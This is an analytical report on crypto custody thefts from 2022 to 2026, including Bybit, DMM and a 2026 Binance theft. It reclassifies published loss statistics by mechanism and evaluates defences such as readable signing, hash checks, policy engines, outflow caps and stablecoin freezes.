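Chainalysis counted $3.8 billion in thefts in 2022 and found that more than 82% came from DeFi services, according to OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* (2023). This breakdown, the best known for that year, groups thefts by type of victim, so it does not show what share was due to stolen keys.

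The dollar losses from stolen DeFi keys may well have fallen in 2023, even though their share of total DeFi losses rose to 47.8% from the 22.0% Halborn had reported for earlier years. Total DeFi losses fell by 63.7% in 2023, so 47.8% of that year's losses equals only about 17% of the previous year's total. This comparison is rough because Halborn's figure covers several years and only the largest hacks.

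The 2024 figure, 43.8%, became the usual support for the claim. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that key compromises accounted for "the majority" of stolen crypto, although the figure is less than half. FullyCrypto (2024) listed much smaller shares for the other categories, including 8.5% for flaws in contract code.

Chainalysis, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Hacking Still a Major Threat* (2024), used the $305 million theft from DMM Bitcoin to illustrate the danger of key compromise. It published its figures on 19 December, a few days before the FBI and its partners said that the attackers had probably altered a genuine payment request. Reclassifying the DMM theft as signer deception would lower the share attributed to key compromise from 43.8% to about 30%. If Chainalysis also counted WazirX as a key compromise, which is unclear, reclassifying that theft too would lower the share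 to about 19%. The two thefts together make up about 25%, so signer deception would then have accounted for more of the losses than key theft.

CertiK's *2024 Q2H1 Hack3d Report* seems to have classed the DMM theft as phishing rather than private key compromise from the start. It attributed $170.1 million to private key compromise in the second quarter of 2024, which is less than the DMM theft alone. Phishing, at $433.7 million, was the only category large enough to include it.

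### Counting 2025 both ways

Bybit lost its money through valid signatures from three people who still had their keys. TRM Labs put infrastructure attacks at $2.2 billion in 2025, out of $2.87 billion stolen, and Bybit at $1.46 billion. Anyone who reads "infrastructure" as "stolen keys" gets a share of 76%. Moving Bybit to another category while keeping it in the year's total gives

(2.2 − 1.46)/2.87 ≈ 26%

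Stolen keys accounted for at most 26% of losses, because the remaining $740 million also includes attacks on servers and staff accounts. TRM attributed 12.1% of losses to errors in code and 9.6% to attacks on the way protocols work. Stolen keys may have cost more than either of these, but signer deception cost far more than stolen keys, with Bybit alone accounting for 51% of losses.

The same adjustment to Hacken's figures cuts the share for access control exploits from 53% to about 16%, below the 24% that Hacken attributed to phishing scams.

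Chainalysis must have counted the Bybit theft as a private key compromise. Its report on 2025, which Asia Times republished, attributed 88% of first-quarter losses to such compromises. If the $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit had been in the other 12%, losses for the quarter would have been at least $12.5 billion, but Chainalysis counted only $3.4 billion for the whole year.

CertiK reclassified the Bybit theft during 2025. In its midyear report, it ranked "wallet compromise" as the costliest type of attack in the first half of the year, when losses totaled $2.47 billion. Bybit accounted for more than half of that total, so its loss must have been counted as wallet compromise. By December, CertiK ranked supply-chain attacks as the costliest type, with $1.45 billion lost in two incidents, almost all of it at Bybit. The new label is better because the attackers reached Bybit through Safe, but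 anyone comparing the two reports might wrongly think that attackers had changed their methods.

TRM's figures for the first half of 2026 have a similar problem. The firm attributes 76% of the $972 million lost to infrastructure and operational compromise, which it describes as "chiefly private-key and seed-phrase theft" (a seed phrase is a list of words from which a wallet can recreate its keys). But Drift and KelpDAO account for $577 million of the roughly $739 million in that category, and in April TRM had not described either as a theft of keys. If those two are not counted as key theft, stolen keys account for at most 17% of the half-year's losses.

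The classification matters even more when October is included. TRM's later figures imply that thieves took about $8.7 billion in 2026 up to and including the Binance theft, which alone made up 73% of the total. Key compromise is therefore either by far the leading cause of theft in 2026 or responsible for no more than 27% of the amount stolen, depending on whether a firm counts the Binance theft as key compromise. The lower figure fits the evidence better, because Binance has found no sign of a leaked key.

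All these shares are of the value stolen. Coding errors caused the most incidents even in TRM's data, accounting for 125 of the 207 hacks in the first half of 2026. A typical hack that year cost about $219,000, so a small project has more reason to worry about its code than the value figures suggest.

### Thefts from shared custody, by mechanism

The table groups 14 thefts of more than $10 million by what went wrong. It includes DMM and Bitget, although public accounts do not establish how many keys or shares their wallets required.

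| Mechanism | Cases, in millions of dollars | Total | Share | Share without Binance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys not independent | Ronin 625, KelpDAO 292, Multichain 237, Harmony 100 | $1.25 billion | 12% | 31% |
| Signer deception | Bybit 1,460, DMM 308, Drift 285, WazirX 235, Radiant 50 | $2.34 billion | 22% | 57% |
| Signing-service takeover | Binance 6,340, Bitget 387 | $6.73 billion | 65% | 9% |
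| Flaw in the protocol or its software | Chainflip 12.6, THORChain 10.7 | $23 million | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Not established | Orbit Chain 81.5 | $82 million | 0.8% | 2% |
| All | 14 thefts | $10.4 billion | 100% | 100% |

Binance accounts for 61% of the money stolen. Without it, signer deception is the costliest mechanism, mostly because of Bybit. Without Bybit as well, the costliest mechanism is keys that were not independent, with 48% of the remaining money. Because the ranking changes each time the largest case is removed, it is a poor basis for predicting the next theft. The number of cases is a little more informative. Five involved deceived signers, and four involved keys that were not independent.

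Thieves reportedly obtained keys or key shares at Ronin, Harmony, THORChain and Chainflip. Those thefts account for $748 million, or 7% of the total. Including Multichain and Orbit Chain, where the evidence is unclear, raises the share to 10%. If Binance is excluded, those shares become 18% and 26%. Copying enough keys to meet the quorum has therefore been a minor cause of loss among thefts from shared custody. This is partly a sign that splitting keys makes them harder to copy.

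Some of these thefts could be classified differently. The KelpDAO theft could count as signer deception, since its verifier's servers signed a transfer that had never happened. Chainflip's thief exploited a networking library, and the signature protocol itself seems to have worked.

A theft from the Liquid Network, a side network for bitcoin, fits none of the mechanisms well. In September 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in Liquid's software to create about 4,000 tokens with no bitcoin behind them, then exchanged them for real bitcoin through the normal withdrawal system. *Why Crypto Security Failures Are Moving Beyond Stolen Private Keys* (Mathawan, 2026) reports that nobody stole a key. The withdrawal system worked correctly, but the ledger it relied on was wrong. The attacker later returned 3,400 bitcoin, so the size of this theft also depends on whether the returned bitcoin is counted.

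The 14 cases are not a complete list. Hacken names six other exchange thefts in 2025, totaling about $352 million, but doesn't describe how the exchanges held their keys. It also describes a theft at the project UXLINK in which attackers took over signers of a multisignature wallet, but doesn't say how much was stolen.

### North Korea's share

Two tracing firms publish long series on how much of the stolen value went to North Korea, and they disagree widely about some years.

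| Period | TRM Labs | Chainalysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 22% | About 45% |
| 2023 | 37% | Slightly over $1.0 billion, share not given |
| 2024 | 39% | About 61% |
| 2025 | 64% | 59% |
| January–April 2026 | 76% | Not given |
| First half of 2026 | 66% | Not given |
| 2026 to late October | 85% | Nearly 89% |

Two of the Chainalysis shares are calculated from its dollar figures, which are $1.7 billion of $3.8 billion in 2022 and $1.34 billion of $2.2 billion in 2024. The 2024 figures come from Help Net Security's *Cryptocurrency hackers stole $2.2 billion from platforms in 2024*. The gaps between the firms' shares are so large that the firms must differ on which thefts were North Korean, how much other thieves took, or both.

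TRM Labs' figure of 76% for North Korea's share of the value stolen in January to April 2026 comes from the Drift and KelpDAO thefts, which made up 3% of incidents. By the end of June, thefts by others had brought the share down to 66%. That summer, TRM also gave the January–April share as 71%. It did not explain the change, but thefts that came to light late could account for it. The 76% figure is easily confused with TRM's 76% for infrastructure attacks and with Chainalysis's finding that North Korea took 76% of the value stolen from crypto services in 2025.

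The day after the Binance theft, TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* put the share, including Binance, at 85% of the value stolen in 2026, or $7.4 billion. Without Binance, the share is about 44%, based on the same figures. Five thefts (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM) account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion that TRM attributes to North Korea since 2017.

Chainalysis's 89% figure covers losses up to 29 October, the day of the Binance theft. *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), a Taiwanese news article from 品傳媒, warned that reports did not make clear whether the figure included that theft. It almost certainly did. At the end of 2025, Chainalysis put North Korea's total haul at $6.75 billion, and it now puts the haul since 2021 alone at $13.24 billion. The difference of about $6.5 billion is far more than North Korea's other known thefts in 2026 could account for.

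### What the loss totals leave out

The statistics cover only successful thefts that someone noticed. *Laundering Race 2025*, by another tracing firm, Global Ledger, acknowledges that victims do not report every hack and that it is not always possible to verify who was responsible. An exchange can hide a small loss more easily than a billion-dollar one, so the totals probably overstate how much of the problem is huge thefts.

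No firm counts the attacks that split keys have stopped. A thief who steals two keys from a wallet that needs three may give up, and the custodian may never find out. If it does find out, it has little reason to publicize a break-in that cost customers nothing. In a rare disclosure, Binance reported blocking 57 North Korean attempts in 2026, but it described attempts to trick its staff and did not say that a missing key share had stopped any of them.

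The totals also do not account for how much money each kind of custody protects. For DeFi, Chainalysis can compare losses with customer deposits, which are public on the blockchain. It found that deposits recovered in 2024 and 2025 while losses stayed low, and suggested that security may have improved or that thieves had moved to other targets. Nobody can make this comparison for split keys, because outsiders cannot see how an MPC wallet divides its key and exchanges seldom disclose it.

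Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of all custodied money sits behind split keys and that 80% of stolen money comes from there. Split keys would seem to be failing, since they account for four-fifths of the losses. But the other 10% of the money would suffer 20% of the losses, so each dollar behind a single key would be more than twice as likely to be stolen:

(20/10) ÷ (80/90) = 2.25

If split keys protected only half of the money, the same losses would mean that they were four times as dangerous as single keys. The published data don't show which of these two situations is real.

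## Checking a transaction before it is signed

Custodians have four main ways to check that signers are approving what they intend. A hardware device can show the transaction payload in plain language, a second computer can recalculate its hash, a simulator can predict its effects, and a policy engine can refuse to sign it. All four compare the payload with a separate record of what the custodian wanted, even if that record is only the signer's memory. An attacker who controls both the payload and that record can get past the check.

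### Readable signing on hardware devices

A Ledger used with Safe's ordinary interface shows very little that a person can judge. According to *Ledger Signing Flow Specification for Safe Transactions*, which covers the Nano X and S Plus models, the owner must first enable blind signing because the device treats the payload as a generic message. Depending on a setting, the device then shows either two long hashes or every field in turn. Showing every field takes 17 steps even for a plain ether transfer, and in a token transfer the *data* field alone fills seven or more screens.

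The specification recommends showing signers hashes instead of the full transaction, because people who page through dozens of screens start approving them without reading, a problem it calls "review fatigue". That makes sense for a signer who has an independently calculated hash to compare with the one on the screen. Other signers would be better off seeing the full transaction, which at least includes the recipient.

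Ledger proposed a standard called ERC-7730 in February 2024 to make the screen both short and readable. A contract's developer writes a descriptor, a file that tells wallets how to present each of the contract's functions. Under the rules in Ethereum's *ERC-7730*, a wallet handles a transfer of the dollar-pegged coin USDT roughly as follows:

1. It checks that the descriptor names the contract and blockchain in the payload, and ignores the descriptor if not.
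2. It hashes the function's description, transfer(address,uint256), and confirms that the first four bytes, a9059cbb, match the start of the *data* field.
3. It reads the amount, 100000000, and looks up the token's ticker and number of decimal places.
4. It shows "Send 100 USDT to", followed by the recipient.

The signer has to trust the descriptor's author and distributor, and the sources of tickers and names, instead of the web page. The standard's security notes describe a worthless token labeled as USDT, and a token with "to vitalik.eth" in its name, which could make the displayed sentence appear to name a different recipient.

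Attackers can also write misleading descriptors for their own contracts. A companion standard, ERC-8176, therefore lets auditors sign statements that a descriptor is accurate, and each wallet has its own set of trusted auditors. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* stresses that being listed in the public registry does not make a descriptor safe. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, points out that auditors have no explicit incentive to write these statements.

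On 12 May 2026, Bruikman's *Clear Signing* (2026) announced that the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, was taking charge of the registry. Other wallet makers had been reluctant to depend on a list that Ledger controlled. Five days earlier, by Four Pillars' count, the registry held 346 descriptors from 44 protocols, including Safe, Uniswap and Tether, but these protocols accounted for only a small fraction of the contracts in active use. Somebody still has to write and update a descriptor for each contract, and wallets have to display it, so WalletConnect, which links wallets to websites, seems too optimistic in writing that the foundation had removed every structural barrier to adoption.

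### Recalculating the hash on a second machine

Signers can use the device's hash setting safely if they calculate the expected hashes on another computer. A program on that computer calculates two hashes from the blockchain, the Safe's address, the nonce and the other transaction fields. The domain hash identifies the wallet and blockchain, and the message hash covers the transaction. If both match the hashes on the device's screen, the device is about to sign exactly the data on the other computer. Changing one digit of the recipient's address would produce a completely different message hash.

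This protection depends on where the data comes from. OpenZeppelin released *Safe Hash Preview*, a calculator that lets signers type in the transaction details or fetch them from Safe's servers, in response to the WazirX, Radiant and Bybit thefts. Fetching is easier, but Patka, Arone and colleagues warn in *Safe Multisig* that an intruder who controls Safe's infrastructure could make the hash from a similar command-line tool match the web page's even though the transaction is malicious. Typing the details avoids this, as long as the recipient and amount come from the person who ordered the payment and not from the page.

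A matching hash shows that nobody swapped the payload, but not that the payload is harmless. *Multisig SOP*, a procedure on an Ethereum notes site, therefore requires signers to also check the recipient, the amount and the *operation* field, and forbids signing an untrusted delegate call. Custodians can't always ban delegate calls, because Safe uses one to bundle several actions into a single transaction. Signers who often approve such bundles may get used to seeing *operation* set to 1, the value for a delegate call, which makes a malicious one easier to miss.

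The procedure also advises against signing payloads with very high nonces. A Safe executes transactions in nonce order, so a thief could hold such a signature for a long time before using it.

Patka and colleagues recommend that signers use different tools from one another. A hash calculator is also software that signers download or open in a browser, and if they all use the same one, a thief who alters it can mislead them all.

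### Simulation

A simulator runs the payload against a copy of the blockchain's current state and lists the results, such as coins moving or a contract changing owner. It works even for contracts that have no descriptor. But it has to receive the real payload, which Radiant's simulation probably did not.

Even a simulation of the real payload can mislead, because an attacker may change the blockchain's state before the transaction executes. Four Pillars describes a contract that appears to pay the user when simulated. Just before the user signs, the attacker changes a value stored in the contract, and the transaction then does something different. Safe wallets may be particularly exposed because their owners can sign hours or days apart. Patka and colleagues tell whoever executes a signed transaction to check it again as though signing it, which leaves an attacker less time to change the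 state after the last check but doesn't eliminate the risk.

### Policy engines that have to sign

People can overlook what a screen shows. A policy engine with its own key or key share can refuse to sign a payload that breaks the custodian's rules. These rules can set limits, list approved addresses, and restrict which contract functions the wallet may call.

The engine's refusal stops a payment only if the wallet cannot sign without the engine. Suppose a custodian gives the engine one of five shares and sets a quorum of three. Four of the ten possible groups of three leave out the engine, so a thief who controls one of those groups can sign without its approval. The wallet therefore has to require the engine's approval separately from the quorum. Owners of a Safe wallet can install a guard, a contract that the wallet calls before it executes a transaction.

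After the Bybit theft, Rivas and colleagues suggested that an internal service could have checked transactions against set policies. A service that checked only the transactions Bybit submitted would never have received this one, because the attackers submitted it themselves. A guard or a required co-signer could have stopped it.

The engine also has to receive the full payload and calculate the hash itself. Otherwise it can sign a transaction it has not checked, as Liminal's software may have done at WazirX. Anyone who can edit the rules can permit a theft, so changing them should require at least as many approvals as a large payment.

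### A disguised delegate call, check by check

Suppose that the payload from the Bybit theft, a delegate call disguised as a transfer, met each of the four checks in turn.

A hardware device set to show hashes would reveal nothing by itself. If it showed every field, the attackers' address would appear at the seventh step, a *value* of zero at the eighth and an *operation* of 1 at the tenth, but a tired signer might press past all three.

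An ERC-7730 display would be shorter, and Four Pillars thinks it could have blocked the attack if it had shown that the payload replaced the contract's logic. But someone would have had to write that description for the attackers' own contract, and the attackers had no reason to. More realistically, the screen would show a delegate call to an unknown contract. Ledger's *Beyond the Quorum* (2025) makes a similar claim for Ledger's own multisignature product, which is plausible because the payload contains both the call type and the contract's address. A badly designed wallet could still mislead signers if it treated the function selector a9059cbb as a token transfer wherever it appeared, because it would then show a harmless transfer of zero tokens. ERC-7730 avoids this by tying each descriptor to particular contracts.

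Comparing hashes would catch the fraud even if the signer did not know what a delegate call was, because the genuine transfer has a different hash. At Bybit, this would have worked even with a tool that fetched the transaction from Safe's server, because that server held the genuine transfer.

A simulator given the true payload would show that no coins left the wallet and that storage slot 0 changed. If it showed only balance changes, the theft would look safer than the large transfer Bybit had intended. The signer would need a simulator that warned about a new implementation contract.

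A policy engine that allowed only ordinary calls to approved addresses would reject the payload for violating both conditions. This check and the typed-in hash comparison are the most dependable of the four checks because neither requires a signer to interpret the payload.

### A well-formed payment from a hijacked service

If intruders control an exchange's signing service and request a payment of 500 ether to their own address, a hardware device and a simulator would correctly show that payment, and a hash calculated from the request would match, as may have happened at DMM Bitcoin.

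Before signing a cold wallet transaction, the signers could discover a theft by asking whoever supposedly ordered the payment. No person reviews a hot wallet transaction, so the policy engine is the only check. A list of approved recipients works for transfers between the exchange's own wallets, but not for customer withdrawals, because customers keep withdrawing to addresses the exchange has never seen.

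Before signing, the engine would have to find a customer's request for 500 ether to that address and confirm that the exchange had debited the customer and had not already sent the ether. This check would also fail if intruders could create the request or replace the engine, as they could if a stolen deployment token like the one at Binance also gave access to the withdrawal database or the engine's servers.

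Restricting the kinds of payload that can be signed would also help. A hot wallet that pays customers needs ordinary payments and token transfers, but has little use for EIP-7702 authorizations. An engine that refused these authorizations would have blocked all fifty that the Binance attackers requested. Exchanges had some warning, since phishers stole about $2.54 million through EIP-7702 batch signatures in August 2025 alone, according to Four Pillars. The restriction would not have stopped the ordinary payments that made up most of the other $3 billion taken from Binance. To stop those, the exchange needed a trustworthy record of customer requests or a limit on how much could leave.

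### What companies changed after Bybit and Binance

Within two weeks of the Bybit theft, Safe had replaced its credentials, rebuilt its infrastructure, deleted all queued transactions and improved its monitoring with the security firm Blockaid, as Murithi reported in *Safe Confirms Full Infrastructure Reset After February Bybit Hack* (2025). It also temporarily disabled direct signing with hardware wallets, so their owners had to connect through WalletConnect. Safe began signing its software releases on 26 February, which adnanthekhan considered an improvement that still left gaps.

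Safe launched Safe Shield in November 2025 and said that it now covered every transaction on Safe, whose wallets held more than $65 billion (Safe, 2025). Its Copilot feature simulates transactions, flags unfamiliar recipients and warns about changes to the wallet's implementation contract, such as the one the Bybit payload made. But Copilot's results appear in the same web interface that the attackers altered in 2025. A similar script could swap the payload after Copilot had examined the genuine transfer, or hide the warning. Copilot is therefore useful for catching dangerous proposals when the interface is intact, but a poor defence against a tampered interface. Safe acknowledges that the tool depends on outside data and cannot guarantee safety.

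Guardian, a feature that Safe offers with the security firm Hypernative, is a better defence against that attack because it installs a guard on the wallet itself. Customers have to ask Safe to activate it, and they set the rules in Hypernative's dashboard. Safe says that removing the guard takes a signed transaction and a 24-hour wait. However, an intruder with access to the dashboard might be able to loosen the rules instead of removing the guard.

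Safe is also testing Safenet, a network that spreads the checking among several organizations. Safe Foundation's *Safe Launches Safenet Beta* names six initial validators, including Safe Labs, and says that fixed rules block unexpected delegate calls. Safe Foundation's *Safenet Beta Q2 Progress, Learnings and What Is Next* reports that the network had flagged 1,398 of 492,628 attestations, about 0.28%. The foundation takes this as a sign that the checks are selective, but the rate doesn't show how many flagged transactions were attacks or how many attacks passed. Validators that apply the same rules will also tend to miss the same things. Safe warns users that the beta performs only basic checks and "might misbehave". Safe still only planned the full version, in which independent "Sentinels" would evaluate transactions.

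In October 2025, Ledger released its multisignature product for Ethereum and four related networks and promised versions for Bitcoin and Solana (Ledger, 2025). The product works with existing Safe wallets, but Ledger charges a fee on transfers. Critics quoted in Protos' *Ledger faces backlash for charging fees on ‘free’ security upgrade* objected to paying extra to fix what many saw as a flaw in the device. Protos estimated that the fee would bring in over $70 million a year if it applied to all of Safe's roughly $140 billion in annual transfers, which implies a rate of about 0.05%. Four Pillars reported that Trezor had scheduled the full version of its readable signing for late in the second quarter of 2026.

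Other companies gave advice or described their changes in general terms. Dfns lists Fireblocks, Ledger and Binance among the companies that recommended fixes after the Bybit theft, including ending blind signing and using approved addresses. Fireblocks also contributed to the ERC-7730 project. Bybit reported nine security audits within a month and more than 50 new measures, but these totals don't show whether its signers now compare hashes independently.

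Binance described the risk controls it added after it was itself robbed, but did not make clear whether the servers holding its key shares now receive full payloads or check them against customers' requests.

### Faults in the devices themselves

Even a perfect check before signing cannot stop a thief who already has the key. In 2026, thieves obtained keys from two kinds of hardware wallet without deceiving anyone about a transaction.

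The first was Coldcard, a Bitcoin-only device made by Coinkite. On 30 July thieves took about 1,083 bitcoin from 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes. *Coldcard Users Lose $89m After Bitcoin Wallet Is Hacked* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that within days the total had reached 1,367 bitcoin, worth about $89 million, from 4,385 addresses. A firmware bug dating from 2021 sometimes caused devices to create a wallet's master key with a predictable number generator instead of the hardware one, so the attackers could reproduce those keys on their own computers.

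Newer Coldcard models had a milder form of the problem. Their keys contained about 72 bits of randomness instead of 128, so a thief had 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, times fewer possibilities to try. Owners of the older models were safe if they had added at least 50 private dice rolls when creating the key, which supply

50 × log₂ 6 ≈ 129 bits

of randomness on their own. A strong passphrase also protected them. Coinkite released corrected firmware, but an update cannot make an existing key harder to guess, so owners of vulnerable keys had to move their coins.

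The other thefts involved physically altered Ledger devices. White, in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*, reported in October that users of more than 300 wallets had lost between $86 million and $93 million. Ledger said the devices appeared to have come from CryptoBilis, a reseller in Southeast Asia, and confirmed an unauthorized implant in at least one. Researchers who opened affected devices found an extra chip and antenna that captured the seed phrase and sent it to the attacker over a mobile network, so a device could expose the key even if it displayed every transaction accurately.

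A multisignature wallet can stay secure despite one guessable key or one tampered device if its other keys are sound. When the Coldcard thefts began, Galaxy Research, which was tracking them, urged owners of single-signature wallets in particular to move their funds. But if a custodian creates all its keys on one device model, or buys all its devices from one reseller, a single fault could compromise enough keys to authorize a theft. Using devices from several makers reduces the risk of a shared flaw, and buying them through separate suppliers reduces the risk of widespread tampering.

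## Limiting the loss after a valid signature

A thief with a valid signature can take only what the wallet and the ledger allow that signature to move, which for an ordinary account is everything in it. A custodian can reduce the potential loss in advance by keeping less money in the account, or by holding the money in a contract that restricts how much can leave, how fast and to whom. Once the coins have gone, the custodian depends on other people to freeze them.

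### Where a limit has to run

A limit does little if the intruder can change it. If the hourly maximum is a setting in the signing service, an intruder who hijacks that service, as the Binance attackers did, can raise the maximum or skip the check. A separate policy engine whose signature the wallet requires would still enforce the limit after that break-in, unless the intruder also reached the engine's servers. A limit in a contract on the blockchain applies even if every signer approves the theft, because the network runs the contract's code for every transaction.

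MPC wallets on Ethereum usually can't have a spending limit enforced by the ledger, because the ledger treats them as ordinary accounts. EIP-7702 lets an owner attach code with a spending limit to the account, but the account's key can still sign an ordinary payment that bypasses the code. To enforce a limit, the custodian would have to hold most of the coins in a contract that limits how fast the MPC wallet can withdraw them. Bitcoin's scripting rules can delay spending but can't cap the hourly outflow, so a bitcoin custodian depends more on small balances and a required co-signer.

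| Rule | Where to enforce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum hot-wallet balance | The contract or cold wallet that refills it | Theft of the balance itself |
| Hourly transfer limit | The contract that holds the coins | Theft below the limit |
| Delay with a veto | The contract that holds the coins | Theft that nobody notices in time |
| Approved destinations | The contract, with a delay before additions take effect | Theft from wallets that must pay new customer addresses |
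| Ban on delegate calls | A guard on a Safe wallet | Ordinary payments to the thief |
| Automatic halt | The contract or the ledger's own rules | Coins that have already left |

### A cap on the hourly outflow

If a contract releases at most C dollars per hour, and the custodian stops the thief T hours after the theft begins, then

loss ≤ C × T

T ends when the thief can take no more, which may be long after the first alarm. Blockaid detected the sweep of Binance 14 in under two minutes, but Binance needed 3 hours and 46 minutes to cancel the attacker's control of the wallet. The first $2.5 billion left in a single transaction, so neither time affected that loss, though both would have affected it greatly if there had been a cap. The table applies the formula to a wallet holding $2.5 billion.

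| Cap per hour | Loss if stopped after 2 minutes | After 1 hour | After 3 hours 46 minutes | Time to pay out the whole wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $0.8 million | $25 million | $94 million | 100 hours |
| $100 million | $3.3 million | $100 million | $377 million | 25 hours |
| $500 million | $17 million | $500 million | $1.9 billion | 5 hours |

These figures assume that the allowance builds up evenly from the moment the theft begins. A simpler contract might reset it every hour. A thief could then take $100 million at 8:59 and another $100 million at 9:00.

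Capping the size of each payment is much weaker, since a thief can split $2.5 billion into 2,500 payments of $1 million. Separate caps for each token have a similar problem. Binance 14 lost ether and 63 kinds of token, so a cap of $10 million an hour on each would have allowed up to $640 million in the first hour. The contract needs a single cap on the total in dollars, so it also needs a price source that the thief can't falsify.

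For an MPC hot wallet that draws on a contract, the thief can also take the balance B that is already in the wallet:

loss ≤ B + C × T

With $200 million in the wallet and refills of $100 million an hour, a theft lasting 3 hours and 46 minutes would cost at most $577 million. If the custodian stopped the refills after ten minutes, the maximum would be $217 million, even if it took hours to regain control of the wallet. Binance instead kept sending money into Binance 14 while the attacker controlled it.

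The cap delays withdrawals whenever customers ask for more than C. Suppose they request $150 million an hour for six hours and the cap is $100 million an hour. Unpaid requests grow by $50 million an hour and reach $300 million, so the last customer waits three hours. If frightened customers ask for all $2.5 billion at once, the last one waits 25 hours, and news of the queue may lead others to join it. The custodian could let people outside the signing service raise the cap on busy days, but then it has to protect that power as carefully as the money.

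An uncapped theft also delays withdrawals. Binance suspended them for everyone and restored them in phases. Smith (2026) reported in *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens* that customers holding litecoin and five other tokens were due to regain access 15 days after the theft. A capped exchange would probably also have shut down for security checks, but it would have had a much smaller loss to cover.

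### Delays, vetoes and guards

A delay gives the custodian time to cancel a payment it did not intend. The contract records the approved payment, waits for a set period such as 24 hours, and then carries it out unless someone with a veto key cancels it. A thief who steals a veto key can block payments but can't take money. The custodian can therefore give veto keys to several people and let each of them cancel payments alone, although it would not let a single holder of a signing key approve them.

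THORChain's rules also make it easier to halt the network than to spend from a vault. A vault with 18 nodes needs 12 of them to sign, but any one node can pause trading for about an hour, and three can vote to halt trading or signing across the network. Each node can use its pause only once per cycle of roughly three days, so a single operator can't keep the network shut. Four nodes can overturn a halt that three have voted for, and five can restore it. In May the operators used these powers only after the thief had emptied the vault, because nothing on the other blockchains delayed the thief's payments.

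A delay works only if someone notices the payment before the delay ends. At Drift, where administrative changes took effect immediately, a 24-hour delay would have given the team a day to spot the transfer of control. At Ronin, the same delay would have ended about five days before Sky Mavis learned of the theft. The contract should therefore trigger an alert for every payment it queues.

Most customers won't wait a day for a withdrawal, so long delays suit cold wallets and changes to the rules. If a quorum can raise the cap or remove the guard immediately, a thief with enough signatures will do that first. Even large systems often lack a delay on such changes. L2BEAT, a site that tracks layer-2 networks (secondary blockchains that settle on Ethereum), found that 79 of 83 networks give users no time to withdraw before a software change takes effect, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle,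 Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

A spending cap alone would not have protected Bybit. The fraudulent transaction moved no coins, so it would have passed a check on the amount, and the attackers' replacement code could then have ignored the cap. A cap therefore also needs a guard that restricts delegate calls and destinations, both for transactions that the owners sign and for those that modules execute.

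### Separate vaults and automatic halts

Dividing money among vaults limits the loss only if a thief has to break into each one separately. THORChain lost only one of its five vaults because each had its own key. Binance had also spread its coins over many wallets, but one signing service could sign for them. Within 12 minutes after Binance 14 was swept, ten more Binance wallets on four blockchains had sent funds to the same address, according to FintecDaily.

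A cap on each wallet can be less effective when one service signs for many wallets. If the service signs for eleven wallets and each can release $100 million an hour, a thief who hijacks it can take $1.1 billion an hour. An Ethereum contract can't count payments on Bitcoin, so the custodian has to set a total limit and divide it among the blockchains in advance.

An automatic halt shortens T from hours to minutes, but that may still be too slow. *币安惊魂夜*, a Chinese news article by 龙, reports that all 18,270 stolen bitcoin, worth about $1.4 billion, left Binance in a single block. A monitor that waited for confirmed payments would have raised the alarm only after all the bitcoin were gone. One that counted signing requests could have reacted earlier, if it ran outside the hijacked service.

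Halts also block honest customers when the alarm is false, so staff are tempted to investigate before acting. A cap limits the loss while they do. With a cap of $25 million an hour, a thief could take at most about $4 million during a ten-minute investigation.

### Freezing the stolen coins

About 44% of Binance's loss was in accounts that were frozen. Most of this was in stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC, can each blacklist an address in their token's contract, and the contract then rejects transfers from that address.

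Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Tether's chief executive later said the company had frozen more than $1.5 billion in total. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said in EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) that the two companies together blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour.

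Later totals differ slightly. The day after the theft, Binance put the total at about $3 billion, while TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* gave $2.7 billion. Elliptic's 44%, published in early November, comes to about $2.83 billion, and Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) put the frozen amount at $2.85 billion on 22 November.

The thieves tried to trade the stolen assets before they could be frozen. They traded so hastily that they lost about $119 million to bad prices, according to an estimate by the data firm Bitquery in The Straits Times' *Frantic Binance hackers created windfall for crypto traders* (2026). That is less than 2% of what they stole, so the trades were probably worth it to them. By the end of October they held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, and neither coin has an issuer who can block an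 address.

Ether is easier to recover on some layer-2 networks. Arbitrum, one of the largest, has a 12-member Security Council that can change the network's software in an emergency if nine members sign. The council temporarily replaced the software that relays transactions into Arbitrum and used the replacement to move 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB, the network's own token, out of the Binance thieves' address without their key. At the prices Basis Desk listed on 5 November, these coins were worth about $30 million, or 0.5% of the loss. The council had used the same power in April against the KelpDAO thief. The power is also dangerous, because anyone who obtained nine of the council's signatures could take other people's coins in the same way.

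| Theft | Loss | Frozen or recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony, 2022 | $100 million | $1.4 million frozen at two exchanges | 1.4% |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.46 billion | $48.4 million recovered, $30.5 million more frozen | 5% |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion, mostly frozen | 44% |

The Harmony figure comes from The Record's *Binance, Huobi freeze some cryptocurrency stolen in $100 million Harmony hack*, which describes how the two exchanges froze coins that reached accounts there months after the theft.

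Faster reactions explain only part of the difference between Bybit and Binance. Bybit lost almost no stablecoins, whereas Binance lost at least $3.05 billion in USDT and USDC, nearly half of its total loss. The issuers could therefore act directly on much of the money stolen from Binance. An exchange that lost only bitcoin should expect a result much closer to Bybit's, so it makes sense to set tighter caps on bitcoin and ether than on stablecoins.

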